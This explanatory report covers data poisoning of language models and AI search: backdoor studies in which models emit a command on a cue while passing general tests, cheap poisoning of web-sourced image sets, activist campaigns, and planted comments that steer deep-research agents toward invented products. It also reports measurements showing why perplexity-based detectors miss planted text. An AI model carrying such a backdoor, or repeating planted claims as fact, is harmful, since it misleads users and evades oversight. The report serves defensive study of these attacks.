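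The checker flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets, including all six with the religious bias but only one of six with a bias about men as leaders. It flagged none of the 12 neutral datasets, but with so few tested, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 22% by the sampling rule. Using the checker also requires guessing which bias to look for and scoring with the model that wrote the text, because scoring with a different model caused false alarms. The provenance record should therefore name that model.

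### What each defence catches and misses

Websites can stop bulk posting before a crawler arrives by restricting who can post. Graf and colleagues recommend that websites require accounts, limit how fast people can post and moderate repetitive comments. WordPress, a program for running websites, was present on 85.2% of the pages with comments in their sample, so making its default settings safer could protect many sites. Developers can also strip out comments during text extraction, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post.

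These restrictions don't stop a patient attacker with ordinary accounts, or a site owner who plants text on their own pages. Restrictions that excluded every source vulnerable to planted text would also remove a lot of sound medical writing. According to AMPLYFI, 27.4% of the medical concepts in the Nature Medicine study came from vulnerable parts of the collection.

File hashes detect changes made after somebody has approved a collection. Some image collections are only lists of web addresses from which each developer downloads the pictures, and the content at an address can change before the download. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites research in which an attacker could use this weakness to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or around 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for about $60. Hashes in the list would expose the swapped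 files, but they would also flag pictures that a website had only resized, and they can't detect anything planted before the curator calculated them.

Waiting before adding web pages to training data gives moderators time to remove planted text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Editors would undo much of this, but a crawler might copy the pages first. A developer who waits a few weeks and takes only the passages that are still there avoids most short-lived vandalism. Graf and colleagues propose a related check, which compares successive crawls of a page and treats newly added comments as riskier. Both methods fail on pages that few people read, where a planted sentence can stay for years, and both also hold back news and recent corrections.

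Checking claims against a reference catches even fluent false statements if the reference covers the subject. It can't detect a preference for Citroën over Renault, a trigger phrase or the hidden bias in the stories, and it may reject a true report of a side effect that the reference doesn't yet list. Having another model rewrite the text is a weak substitute. Graf and colleagues found that this removed planted gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims.

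A limit on how much of the training data any one source can supply has to apply within each topic. A website that supplies 250 documents on one narrow subject to a collection of billions stays far below any overall limit, but a limit of ten documents per site on that subject would keep out 240 of them. An attacker who spreads comments over hundreds of sites would avoid this limit. It can also exclude good material when one source is better informed than the rest. For example, a local history society may be the only source on a village bridge whose members have read the council's records.

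Testing the trained model can catch faults that all other checks missed. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that use a small clean dataset and access to the model's internals to recognise a poisoned model or a suspicious input. Ordinary questions can reveal planted vaccine claims if a tester asks about vaccines, but they rarely reveal a backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, and produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples without the cue.

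Hu and colleagues therefore also recommend controlling what an agent may do, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky commands. Such controls work whatever the cue is, but they don't stop a chatbot from giving false advice.

Since every defence misses something, developers have to combine them. Suppose an attacker plants 10,000 documents and the developer wants fewer than 100 to get through, because 100 failed to plant the gibberish backdoor (though that number may not be safe for other behaviours). Together, the defences must catch more than 99%, which is why Hu and colleagues say that filters need near-perfect recall. Three filters that each caught 80% and made independent mistakes would let through 0.2³ × 10,000 = 80 documents. But an attacker will look for wording that passes all three, and if the filters all missed the same 20%, 2,000 documents would remain.

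### Activists who publish corrupted text for crawlers

Some people poison training data openly, as a protest. Futurism reported in January 2026 on Poison Fountain, a project to feed AI companies' crawlers enough corrupted text to make the companies' models malfunction. Its organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage it. A source told the news site The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

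A Reddit group about poisoning, r/poison, also started that January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The article says such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary draws on live pages, so this doesn't show that any model learned the story in training.

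Other supporters see poisoning as resistance to companies that use creative work without permission, or to the flood of machine-made content online. In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) accepts that planted data can manipulate models but doubts that planting it amounts to resistance against either.

The 250-document result offers these activists less encouragement than it may seem to. It concerns one behaviour tied to one phrase, whereas making a model worse at everything is a nontargeted attack. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures that kind of damage as

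Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of a clean model) − 1,

where both models read clean text and ε is the share of training tokens that are corrupted. The damage from a given share varies with the size of the model and the length of training, so no single figure applies to all models. The prediction error of Ru and colleagues' models hardly rose when random tokens made up 5% of the data. In a collection of 15 trillion tokens, 5% is 750 billion, or about 450 million documents as long as those that Souly and colleagues planted.

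Fluent falsehoods would probably do more harm than random tokens, but a campaign would still need many participating websites. Futurism asks whether enough people will take part and whether companies will filter the material out. Publicity makes filtering easier because developers who know where the text comes from can exclude the source without assessing the text itself.

Whatever gets through may hurt people who have no part in the dispute. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a huge risk of collateral damage. People also read the false stories themselves, and someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine cannot know that a protester wrote the source of the answer. Large companies can protect themselves better because they can afford licensed text and more checking. Graf and colleagues point out that developers who publish their data sources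 and filters give attackers more information to work with. A campaign against the biggest firms could therefore do the most damage to a small team building an open model for a language with few websites.

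## User comments as sources for live AI answers

Developers can spend months cleaning training data, but a search tool has only seconds to check a comment posted that morning. To produce a live answer, the tool searches for pages, selects passages from them and rewrites the passages as one text. Each stage can give a comment too much weight or remove the context that showed readers how to interpret it.

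### How a joke became cooking advice

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, AI-written summaries above the search results, to all users in the United States. One of them suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to pizza sauce so that the cheese would stick. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* traced the advice to an 11-year-old Reddit post. Anyone reading the post on Reddit would have seen the author's obscene user name and probably taken the advice as a joke, but the summary repeated the measurement in the tone of a recipe.

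Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the mistakes, explains that the feature uses Google's ordinary search ranking as well as what a model learned in training, and that Google designed it to show only information that top results support. This makes it harder for the model to invent an answer, but a joke on a highly ranked page also counts as support. The glue answer matched its source, so a program that compared the two would have found nothing wrong.

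According to Google, wrong summaries usually come from misread questions, misread nuances of language or a shortage of good pages, which it calls a "data void". Its example of a data void is another answer from the same weeks, which recommended eating rocks. Hardly anyone had ever asked how many rocks to eat, and one of the few pages on the subject was a satire that a geological software company had republished. Google blamed the glue answer on sarcastic or trolling forum posts, but a shortage of good pages may have contributed too. Far fewer pages discuss cheese sliding off pizza than pizza in general, and a forum thread that asks about the problem in everyday words can match a search better than a recipe does.

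Google made more than a dozen changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, drew less on satire, and limited user-generated content in answers that could give misleading advice. It also stopped showing summaries for some searches where they weren't helping. The company reported that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with a summary had produced a content policy violation. The policies cover harmful or obscene material but not harmless falsehoods, so this figure isn't an error rate.

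The glue advice then came back from a different source. Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, describes a test in which The Verge asked how much glue to put on pizza and got a summary that repeated the advice, citing a Business Insider article about the original mistake. Limiting forum posts could not have prevented this, because the source was a news site. An article that reports a false claim has to repeat it, and a summary that takes only the repeated sentence presents the article as support for the claim. When Fortune's reporters tried similar searches, no summary appeared.

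Tom's Guide's *Google continues to backpedal away from AI Overviews* reported that Google's AI summaries were using about 86% less material from Reddit and 99.7% less from Quora, a question-and-answer site. But when Liu, Hong and colleagues later put 120 questions to ten AI search tools in March 2026, Google's AI search cited Reddit more often than any other site (*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, 2026).

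### Which Reddit comments reach an answer

Reddit has its own AI search, Reddit Answers, which writes summaries from discussions across the site. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited it in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, using 10,000 questions based on real posts. The posts came from ten large and ten small communities where people ask for advice about subjects such as money, health, law and family. They submitted every question three times, about five hours apart. They also collected the full threads behind the answers, which contained 14.68 million comments.

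Two runs of the same question used exactly the same posts in 41.8% of pairs for the large communities and 24.6% for the small ones. In the large communities, the answers were almost identical in 89.6% of the pairs that used the same posts, but in only one of the 8,657 pairs whose posts differed. Nearly all the variation therefore came from the search stage, and asking a question once shows little about which sources the next user's answer will draw on.

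Since each question came from a real post, the researchers knew of at least one relevant page for every search. The system found that post for 35.7% of the questions from large communities and 42.6% of those from small ones. Popular posts were easier to find. In the large communities, a post with 2.7 times the score of another had 24% higher odds of being found. The researchers also measured how similar the retrieved posts were to the question for 589 questions, and for 79% of these, no retrieved post was a closer match than the original. This comparison favours the original post, because a language model wrote the question from it, but the result suggests that the system often missed a very good match.

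Within the threads it found, the system strongly preferred comments that were already easy to see.

| | Comments in the answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Median rank by votes within the thread | 91st percentile | 45th percentile (comments not selected) |
| Direct responses to the post, not to another comment | 92% | 53% (all comments) |
| Median time after the post | 1.2 hours | 5.9 hours (comments not selected) |
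| Score of zero or less | 0.53% | 5.1% (all comments) |

Style also mattered. A comment's odds of selection were 49% higher for each standard deviation increase in formality. They were 21% lower for each standard deviation increase in how much it sounded like personal experience, and still 14% lower when the researchers compared comments with similar votes, timing and position. Comments that moderators had marked as official were almost never selected. Many of those are probably reminders of the rules, but a moderator's warning about dangerous advice could also be left out.

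Rewriting removed most of the remaining personal voice. In a sample of 1,000 questions, words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments but only 0.06% of the answers written from them. Two general OpenAI models that answered the same questions from web searches also used fewer first-person words than the Reddit comments, but the difference was smaller.

### Popular mistakes and unusual experiences

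Suppose a thread about a stomach medicine contains three comments. The first, a joke remedy posted within ten minutes, has 600 votes. The second, a reply explaining why the remedy is dangerous, has 12. The third, posted the next day, has one vote and reads "Two days of this and my tongue went black."

Someone who scrolls through the thread can read all three. A system that selected comments in the way the audit measured would be most likely to pick the joke. It might miss the correction, because corrections are usually replies to other comments, and in the audit the odds of selection halved with each standard deviation increase in reply depth. The report of a black tongue would be least likely to be selected, since it is late, unpopular and personal. If the system did select it, the answer might say that the medicine can turn the tongue black. This is true of some medicines, but readers would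 not see that the statement rested on one person's experience.

Goyal and colleagues didn't check which comments were true, so the effect on errors is inferred from the kinds of comment the system favours. The study was also observational, so the system may have favoured popular comments partly because they answered the question better, although the preference remained when the researchers checked for this.

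Votes carry useful information. If hundreds of people have freed a jammed washing-machine door, the advice they vote for probably works, and the system is right to avoid comments that most readers rejected. Votes are a poor guide when people reward a comment for being funny, or when few readers have had the experience it describes. A comment about a rare side effect may get one vote because only one reader has seen that side effect.

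How much this affects users depends on the product. Only 18 of the 4,932 citations from the two OpenAI models in the audit were to Reddit. People who use those models are less exposed to forum jokes, but they also miss most of the information that only forum users have.

### A planted comment in a sandbox

A deep-research agent plans a series of web searches, reads the results and writes a long report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) at Cornell Tech tested whether running many searches protects against one bad page. They used 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus programs and how to cancel a subscription. User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages that three open systems retrieved, and the same pages kept appearing for differently worded questions. One video appeared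 in the results for 11 questions about a product comparison.

The researchers placed software between each agent and the search engine rather than posting anything on the web. The software made changes only when the engine returned a chosen page. It then inserted a recommendation of about 13 words for an invented product or service into the short extract that the agent received.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
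|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the search returned the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Reports naming the invention, among those runs | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Reports naming the invention, among all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The three rows are connected by

P(mention) = P(returned) × P(mention given returned).

For Co-STORM, this is 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307. A full calculation would add mentions from runs where the search didn't return the page, but the names were invented and no report from those runs used one.

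The second and third rows are easy to confuse. According to the paper's results section, 38–51% of reports mentioned the invention in runs where the search returned the altered page, and 22–37% did across all runs. The abstract describes the 38–51% figure as the share of reports that cited the planted text.

Longer pages gave limited protection. In another test, the agents received whole Reddit threads, with about 130 planted words at the end of up to three threads per topic. The planted words made up no more than 3.9% of the retrieved text. Reports still named the invented item in 30–53% of the runs that included the planted words, and in 18–31% of all runs. One likely reason is that many questions asked for lists of recommendations, which can easily include another item.

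The subject made a large difference. When the search returned the altered page, 45–100% of reports recommended an invented roadside assistance service, depending on the system, but only 0–30% recommended an invented cryptocurrency investment. No search about weight-loss supplements returned the altered page, probably because health authorities and similar sites dominated the results. Each figure comes from a small number of runs.

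GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the reports, so newer models might be easier or harder to mislead. On the live web, a planted comment also has to get past moderation and into the search engine's index, which adds another factor to the formula. If half of planted comments did both, Co-STORM's overall rate would fall from 30.7% to about 15%.

Zhang and colleagues could not run the attack on commercial agents without posting false text for real users to find, so they only counted those agents' citations. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's Deep Research. Gemini is clearly more exposed to planted comments, but citation counts don't show how either agent would treat one.

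### Sellers and a false report of a death

Companies already post on forums for chatbots to find. In May 2026 the moderators of r/Biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, announced a ban on new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the moderators accused sellers of secretly flooding the community with posts meant for AI search tools. Their account shows that companies are trying to influence chatbots, but not how often they succeed, because moderators can't see the answers that chatbots build from these posts.

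The Cornell team estimated the possible effect in its sandbox, using 460 questions based on real posts about supplements and similar substances, most of which US regulators haven't approved. The search returned an altered page for 21.5% of the questions. The report recommended an invented compound in 46.5% of those cases, or 10% of all 460. That rate is lower than in the main test because the questions were more varied, but it is still high for medical advice.

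The practice extends well beyond supplements. Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes brands that disguise marketing as ordinary posts so that chatbots will mention the brands. Reddit has content deals with OpenAI and Google, so a post there is valuable to a seller even if few people read it.

Liu and colleagues tested such a service by paying a marketing company $14. Within 28 minutes, the company published 13 posts about an invented research technique. Within another hour, the Chinese AI search tool Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated made-up details from it. The price was low enough that it need not deter anyone, though a single purchase can't show how often these services succeed.

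The cause of a false answer isn't always clear from the answer itself. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reported in June 2026 on an error in the search engine's AI summary. Groups that publish corrupted text as a protest may have planted the story, but it could also have come from an ordinary joke or from a model that misread an accurate page. Finding the cause would require the list of pages the system fetched and their text at the time.

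### An invented concept, and what happened to other topics

In the most direct experiment on the live web, Liu and colleagues published articles about the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", a spacecraft technology they had made up. Within seven days, 8 of the 10 AI search tools tested cited the articles. This shows how quickly new public posts can enter AI answers, but it doesn't measure the effect of a single comment, because the posts were full articles on blogs, video sites and similar platforms, and none was on Reddit.

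In the same experiment, articles with invented statistics about whether AI will replace junior programmers reached only three tools, as did articles about an invented keyboard. Many pages already covered the programmer question and probably competed with the new articles. But the topics also differed in other ways, so competition can't be confirmed as the cause.

Tools often cited a page without using its claims. Once a tool had cited an article about the keyboard, 36.4% of its later answers cited one, but only 4.7% repeated the made-up details. For the Cactus Gravity Protocol, the figures were 62.9% and 32.2%. A count of citations therefore overstates how often false claims reach the reader, at least for some topics.

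A follow-up with ten more invented topics, including a snack shop, a television show and a theme park, suggests that most inventions do spread, despite the weak results for the keyboard and the programmer question. Nine of the ten topics got at least one citation, and 32.4% of all 2,100 answers cited the planted posts. The number of tools that cited a topic ranged from none, for a scented storage box, to eight, for a photography project. All ten subjects were new to the web, so few accurate pages competed with the planted posts. The results are weaker evidence about subjects that thousands of good pages already cover.

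### Blocking user content or trying to detect planted text

Each remedy for a search tool reduces one factor in the Cornell formula. The tool can return fewer bad comments, or it can be made less likely to present a returned comment as fact in its answer. Halving either factor halves the overall rate.

Blocking every page with user-generated content reduces the first factor to zero for the blocked sites. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM by excluding eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, because the system didn't search for replacements. Another model scored the reports for coverage, relevance, depth and novelty, and their average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

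The researchers conclude that blocking makes reports worse, though a drop of 0.04 is weak evidence. They argue that these scores mainly reflect how well the model writes and are barely affected by the loss of first-hand accounts. This is plausible because a fluent report on washing machines could score well even if it left out the one trick that opens the door. A fair test would be to ask people with the problem whether the report solved it. Blocking also leaves a tool exposed to public sites that aren't on the list. In the March 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues, six to ten of each tool's ten most-cited sites accepted posts from ordinary users.

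Google limits user content only for questions where it could mislead, which keeps more of its benefit than limiting it for every question. But the system has to recognise those questions, and some, such as a question about pizza, look harmless.

Detecting planted text would let a tool keep the honest comments, but the detectors in the Cornell tests were unreliable. The researchers compared 300 altered extracts with 300 ordinary ones of the same length. Given a random extract of each kind, the best of three statistical methods would identify the altered one 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The planted text also had lower perplexity than real comments, meaning that a language model could predict it more easily. A filter that removes high-perplexity text, the usual defence against attacks that use garbled text, would therefore be more likely to remove real comments than planted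 ones.

Checking the finished report didn't help either. Co-STORM's altered reports had an average similarity of 0.86 to the clean report on the same question, while clean reports on the same topic averaged 0.72 to one another. So one added recommendation changes a report less than rewording the question does. A deployed system also wouldn't have a clean version to compare with.

A tool could instead have a language model judge each extract before using it. The researchers calculated that this would increase the number of model calls by 7–11% if it covered only user-generated pages, and by 33–61% if it covered every page. They didn't measure how many planted comments it would catch. Because planted comments are rare, most of the comments it flagged would probably be honest, such as a real customer's praise for a small restaurant.

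### Independent confirmation

A tool can require two sources before it states a claim as fact. Suppose that a page on some subject has a 5% chance of containing a particular mistake. If two pages are independent, the chance that both contain it is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If the second page copied the first, the chance is still 5%. When a share c of the apparent confirmations are copies, the chance is

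0.05 × (c + (1 − c) × 0.05).

With c = 0.5, this gives 2.6%. If half of the confirmations are copies, the rule removes only about half of the risk instead of 95%.

Copies are common enough to matter. One team wrote all the articles about the Cactus Gravity Protocol and published them on nine platforms, so a tool that counted websites would have found nine sources instead of one. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and a detector classed about 16% of the cited pages as AI-generated. The detector will have made some mistakes, and AI-generated pages aren't necessarily wrong. But two such pages may both be based on the same forum thread, with nothing on either page to show it.

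The rule should therefore count origins instead of pages. A tool can treat pages as one source if they have nearly the same wording, cite each other, or appeared on the same afternoon with the same unusual figures. It also has to check that the second source agrees with the first. The Business Insider article, for example, included the glue advice only to report it as a mistake.

Even a careful version of this rule would reject some true claims, such as the first report of a new side effect. A tool that omits every unconfirmed claim would miss all such reports, while Reddit Answers at least sometimes includes them.

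### Labelling a claim as one person's comment

Goyal and colleagues suggest that AI search should attribute first-person accounts and separate them from patterns that many people report. An answer about the medicine could read: "One Reddit user wrote that their tongue turned black after two days. The manufacturer's label also lists this effect." If there were no second source, the answer could include that fact. Readers would learn about the unusual experience and how little evidence there was for it.

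Attributing the claim to a user would also have helped with the glue advice. "A Reddit user suggested adding glue" sounds much less like a recipe, and a link to the thread would have let readers see the tone. Reddit Answers already quotes comments and links to them, but most of its text is written in a single narrator's voice. A link helps only readers who follow it, so the attribution has to be in the same sentence as the claim.

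Nobody in the audit tested such labels on users. The label "one user's experience" would help a company that posts as a satisfied customer, because people tend to trust other customers more than advertisements. The label should therefore describe what is known about the post, such as "an anonymous post from last week that no other source confirms", and not vouch for the person behind it. Labels also make answers longer, and an answer with twenty qualified sentences is tiring to read, so they are most useful for claims about health, money and safety.

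### Declining to answer

Some questions have no good pages, and the best response to them is an ordinary list of links. A simple calculation shows when. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, B the benefit of a right answer and L the harm from a wrong one. Answering does more good than harm on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)L, which means

p > L / (B + L).

If a wrong pizza tip does as much harm as a right one does good, the tool should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. For a medicine dose, if a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold rises to 99%. The probability of being right, p, is hard to estimate. A fluent summary sounds equally certain whether it draws on fifty pages or one joke, so the estimate should depend on the number and quality of independent sources, not on how confident the text sounds.

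Existing refusals may not work this way. Reddit Answers declined about 1% of the questions in the audit, and the decision whether to decline was the same across its three runs 99.5% of the time, even though the sources often differed. The decision therefore seems to depend on the question, not on the evidence the search finds. The reason given in one refusal was that the AI has no physical body and can't go to the emergency room. Google's restrictions on when summaries appear also seem to work mainly by type of question. Filtering by question type takes little computation and would catch the question about eating rocks, but it can't identify a sensible question whose best match is a joke.

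Declining to give a summary also has a drawback. People may click on the same forum thread and believe it, although they will at least see the user names, the replies and the date.

### Moderation on the platform

Moderators can remove a planted comment before any search tool finds it, which protects all the tools. They also know their community, so they can recognise a running joke or a seller with a new account. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit's own AI tools reduced users' exposure to spam by 20% and help to remove nearly 2 million fake votes a day. Removing fake votes matters because AI search favours popular comments. But these figures cover all spam, so they don't measure the share of posts aimed at chatbots that Reddit catches.

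Moderation can be too broad. r/Biohackers' ban on new threads about peptides blocks sellers, but it also blocks people who want to warn others about a bad reaction. A community could instead require an older account for such posts, or collect them in one thread that moderators watch closely. Either would slow down sellers without blocking everyone else, though a company with old accounts could still get through. The posts that Liu and colleagues bought came from accounts with a history of posting about unrelated businesses.

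Deleting a post doesn't immediately remove it from AI answers. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles after the measurements on day 11 and kept asking the tools the same questions. Doubao still cited the deleted articles about the Cactus Gravity Protocol on each of the experiment's four remaining days, and several other tools also kept citing deleted pages. The tools were probably using stored copies that they hadn't refreshed. A tool can shorten this delay by fetching each page again just before it answers and dropping any claim whose source has disappeared.

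## Testing outputs, tracing a fault to its source and repairing it

A user's complaint is often the first sign of a fault that got past the data checks. In *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults between May and August 2025. Of the 1,533 who had used a generative AI chatbot in the past year, 39.5% said they had seen errors or biased examples in its output, and another 24.3% weren't sure. Among the 334 who described their experiences, the largest group, 100 people, reported false information presented as fact, often about Italian history and culture. Another 55 described gender or racial bias, such as pictures showing managers as middle-aged men.

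On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated their awareness that language technology can reproduce biases at 0.89 on average, but their ability to recognise its errors at 0.27. Chatbot users aged 65 and over averaged −0.10 on recognising errors, although they used chatbots to look up facts more often than comparable younger users. Nobody tested whether these self-ratings were accurate. Participants chose to take part, and 69% had degrees, compared with about 15% of Italy's population.

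Complaints can reveal that a fault exists, but they are a poor measure of how common it is. Suppose two groups each receive 1,000 wrong answers. People in the first group notice 40% of them, people in the second notice 10%, and in both groups one in twenty of those who notice complains. The developer then gets 20 complaints from the first group and 5 from the second. Skew is especially hard to notice, because someone who asks for a job reference for Anna never sees what the model would have written for Marco. A drop in complaints after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked, since people may have stopped reporting the problem.

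### Measuring the fault

A tester can measure the fault directly:

1. Define a faulty answer in writing, with examples, so that two people would judge the same answer alike.
2. Write at least ten wordings of the question, including some that don't mention the suspected error, since such questions drew most of the false claims in the bushfire experiment.
3. Ask each wording the same number of times, in a new chat each time and with the settings that users have.
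4. Save every answer with the date, the model's version and any pages the system fetched.

Suppose that 8 of 100 answers are faulty. If p is the observed share, n the number of runs and z = 1.96, a 95% range for the true rate, known as the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For p = 0.08 and n = 100, this gives about 4% to 15%. If the developer changes something and the next 100 runs contain 5 faulty answers, the range is 2% to 11%, so the fault may be as common as before. A model that still failed 8% of the time would produce 5 or fewer faulty answers in about 18% of such tests. The tester would need about 1,060 runs before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 8% to 5%. A bigger improvement is easier to confirm. No faulty answers in 100 runs would be strong evidence of a repair, though the true rate could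 still be as high as 3%.

The calculation treats the runs as independent, but repeats of the same wording aren't. If all 8 faulty answers came from one wording that the tester asked ten times, that wording failed in 80% of its runs and the other nine may be sound. More repeats would measure the failure rates of those ten wordings more precisely, but they wouldn't show how often real users get a faulty answer. Testing new wordings is usually a better use of the time.

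Testers check for skew by changing one detail of a prompt at a time, such as a name, dialect or country. In an invented test, a model answers 200 questions about tenants' rights, each asked in both standard English and a regional dialect. For 18 questions only the answer to the dialect version is faulty, and for 6 only the answer to the standard version. In the other 176 pairs, both answers are faulty or both are sound, so they don't show which version gets worse answers. If dialect made no difference, each of the 24 uneven pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as lopsided as 18 to 6 would happen about 2% of the time.

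Testers can use a neutral change as a comparison. They can swap Anna for Giulia to see how much a reference letter varies when only the name changes, then swap Anna for Marco to see whether gender adds to that variation. Testers who try many details are likely to get false alarms, because at the usual 5% significance threshold about one in twenty harmless changes will appear to matter.

### Separating a live source from a learned error

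If the system uses retrieval, the next step is to repeat the same questions with retrieval switched off. Suppose the wrong opening year for a bridge appears in 30 of 100 answers with retrieval and in none without it. The error then probably comes from a fetched page or from the model misreading one. If the error appears about equally often in both tests, the model has probably learned it. If it appears only without retrieval, the model has also learned it, but the fetched pages were correcting it.

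Switching retrieval off can change more than the source of an answer, because some models give no answer without web pages. A cleaner test is to give the model the saved pages again, first unchanged and then without the suspect sentence. If the wrong year disappears with the sentence, the tester has found the cause. If the wrong year remains and no other page contains it, the model may have misread an accurate page or relied on what it learned in training.

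If the model learned an error in training, a developer can also test saved versions from before and after fine-tuning with the same questions. An error that appears only after fine-tuning probably comes from the fine-tuning data, a few thousand examples or ratings that people can check. If the earlier version has it too, the error probably comes from the pretraining text, and the developer needs a way to search trillions of tokens.

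### Searching the training text

The most direct way to trace a fault to its source is to search the training data for the model's words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for Ai2's open OLMo models. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, and takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

The speed comes from an index called a suffix array. Every position in the training text begins a suffix, which is all the text from that point on. The index lists these suffixes in alphabetical order, so all the suffixes that begin with a given phrase are next to one another. To find a phrase, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. About 42 halvings are enough to search 4.6 trillion positions.

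For each position in an answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest passage that also appears word for word in the training data. It drops passages that lie inside longer ones and keeps the rarest of the rest, about 23 for an answer of 458 tokens. It then fetches up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them with BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words.

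The index files are stored on 40 terabytes of fast disks. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes newer software that builds a compressed index in an eighteenth of the time and with less than a third of the memory needed by the best earlier software of its type.

OLMoTrace's results are related to the answer more often than they are clearly relevant. When GPT-4o scored their relevance from 0 to 3, the top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on 7-token passages of code. On passages of more than 15 tokens with renamed variables, its score for ranking the true source was 30 to 45 percentage points lower than the rival's.

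A matching passage doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, and OLMoTrace's developers warn against assuming it does. The model may have learned the claim from other pages with different wording, or put together a common phrase by itself. The match may even be an article that quotes the error to correct it. A failed search also proves little, since some wrong answers and biases don't come from a single faulty document. The search is more useful for counting how many pages contain an error. If 5 of the 20 pages about the bridge give the wrong year, a checker knows that the error is common enough to affect answers, and which pages to examine.

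### Estimating a document's influence

Influence estimates don't depend on matching words. For a training document z and an answer q, they approximate how much the model's prediction error on q would rise if the developer retrained it without z. The usual score is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here L is the prediction error, and the gradient ∇L(z) lists how the error on z changes when each parameter increases slightly. If the gradients for z and q point the same way, a training step that makes z more probable also makes q more probable. The Hessian H describes how sharply the average error over all the training text curves as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to parameter changes that would sharply raise that average error. Dividing the score by the number of training documents gives the estimated rise in error.

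In a model with one parameter, the two gradients might be 2 and 3, and the curvature might be 4. The score would then be 2 × 3 / 4 = 1.5, and removing z from a collection of 1,000 documents would raise the error on q by about 0.0015.

For a model with a billion parameters, H would have 10¹⁸ entries, so every practical method uses a simplified version. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where any small change in the parameters would increase the error, which is rarely true of neural networks. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains that when this assumption fails, the estimates approximate a different quantity, roughly the effect of giving z less weight while keeping the model close to its present state. The estimates can also miss the combined effect of a group of examples. When five pages repeat a mistake, removing any one changes little because the other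 four remain, so each may get a low score.

Researchers can check the estimates by retraining models. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes a common test. Researchers train models on many random subsets of the data and add up the scores of the documents in each subset. They then check whether ranking the models by these totals gives the same order as ranking them by their actual outputs.

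Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used a more direct test in *Under the Influence*. They trained small models with and without the sentences that expressed certain facts or grammatical patterns, then checked whether influence scores identified the removed sentences. For the easiest grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences were ones they had removed. For facts, the best figure was 35%, and 26% for models trained on Wikipedia. Many of the other top sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France. Repeating the experiments would take about 730 hours on a graphics processor, even though the team scored only samples of about 5 million sentences.

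Tracing is harder still when many documents state the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents contained each one. When one document stated each fact, an influence method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10%. A second method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the question reduced TRAK's result to almost zero. Plain word matching with BM25 worked well throughout, helped by the unusual names in the invented facts.

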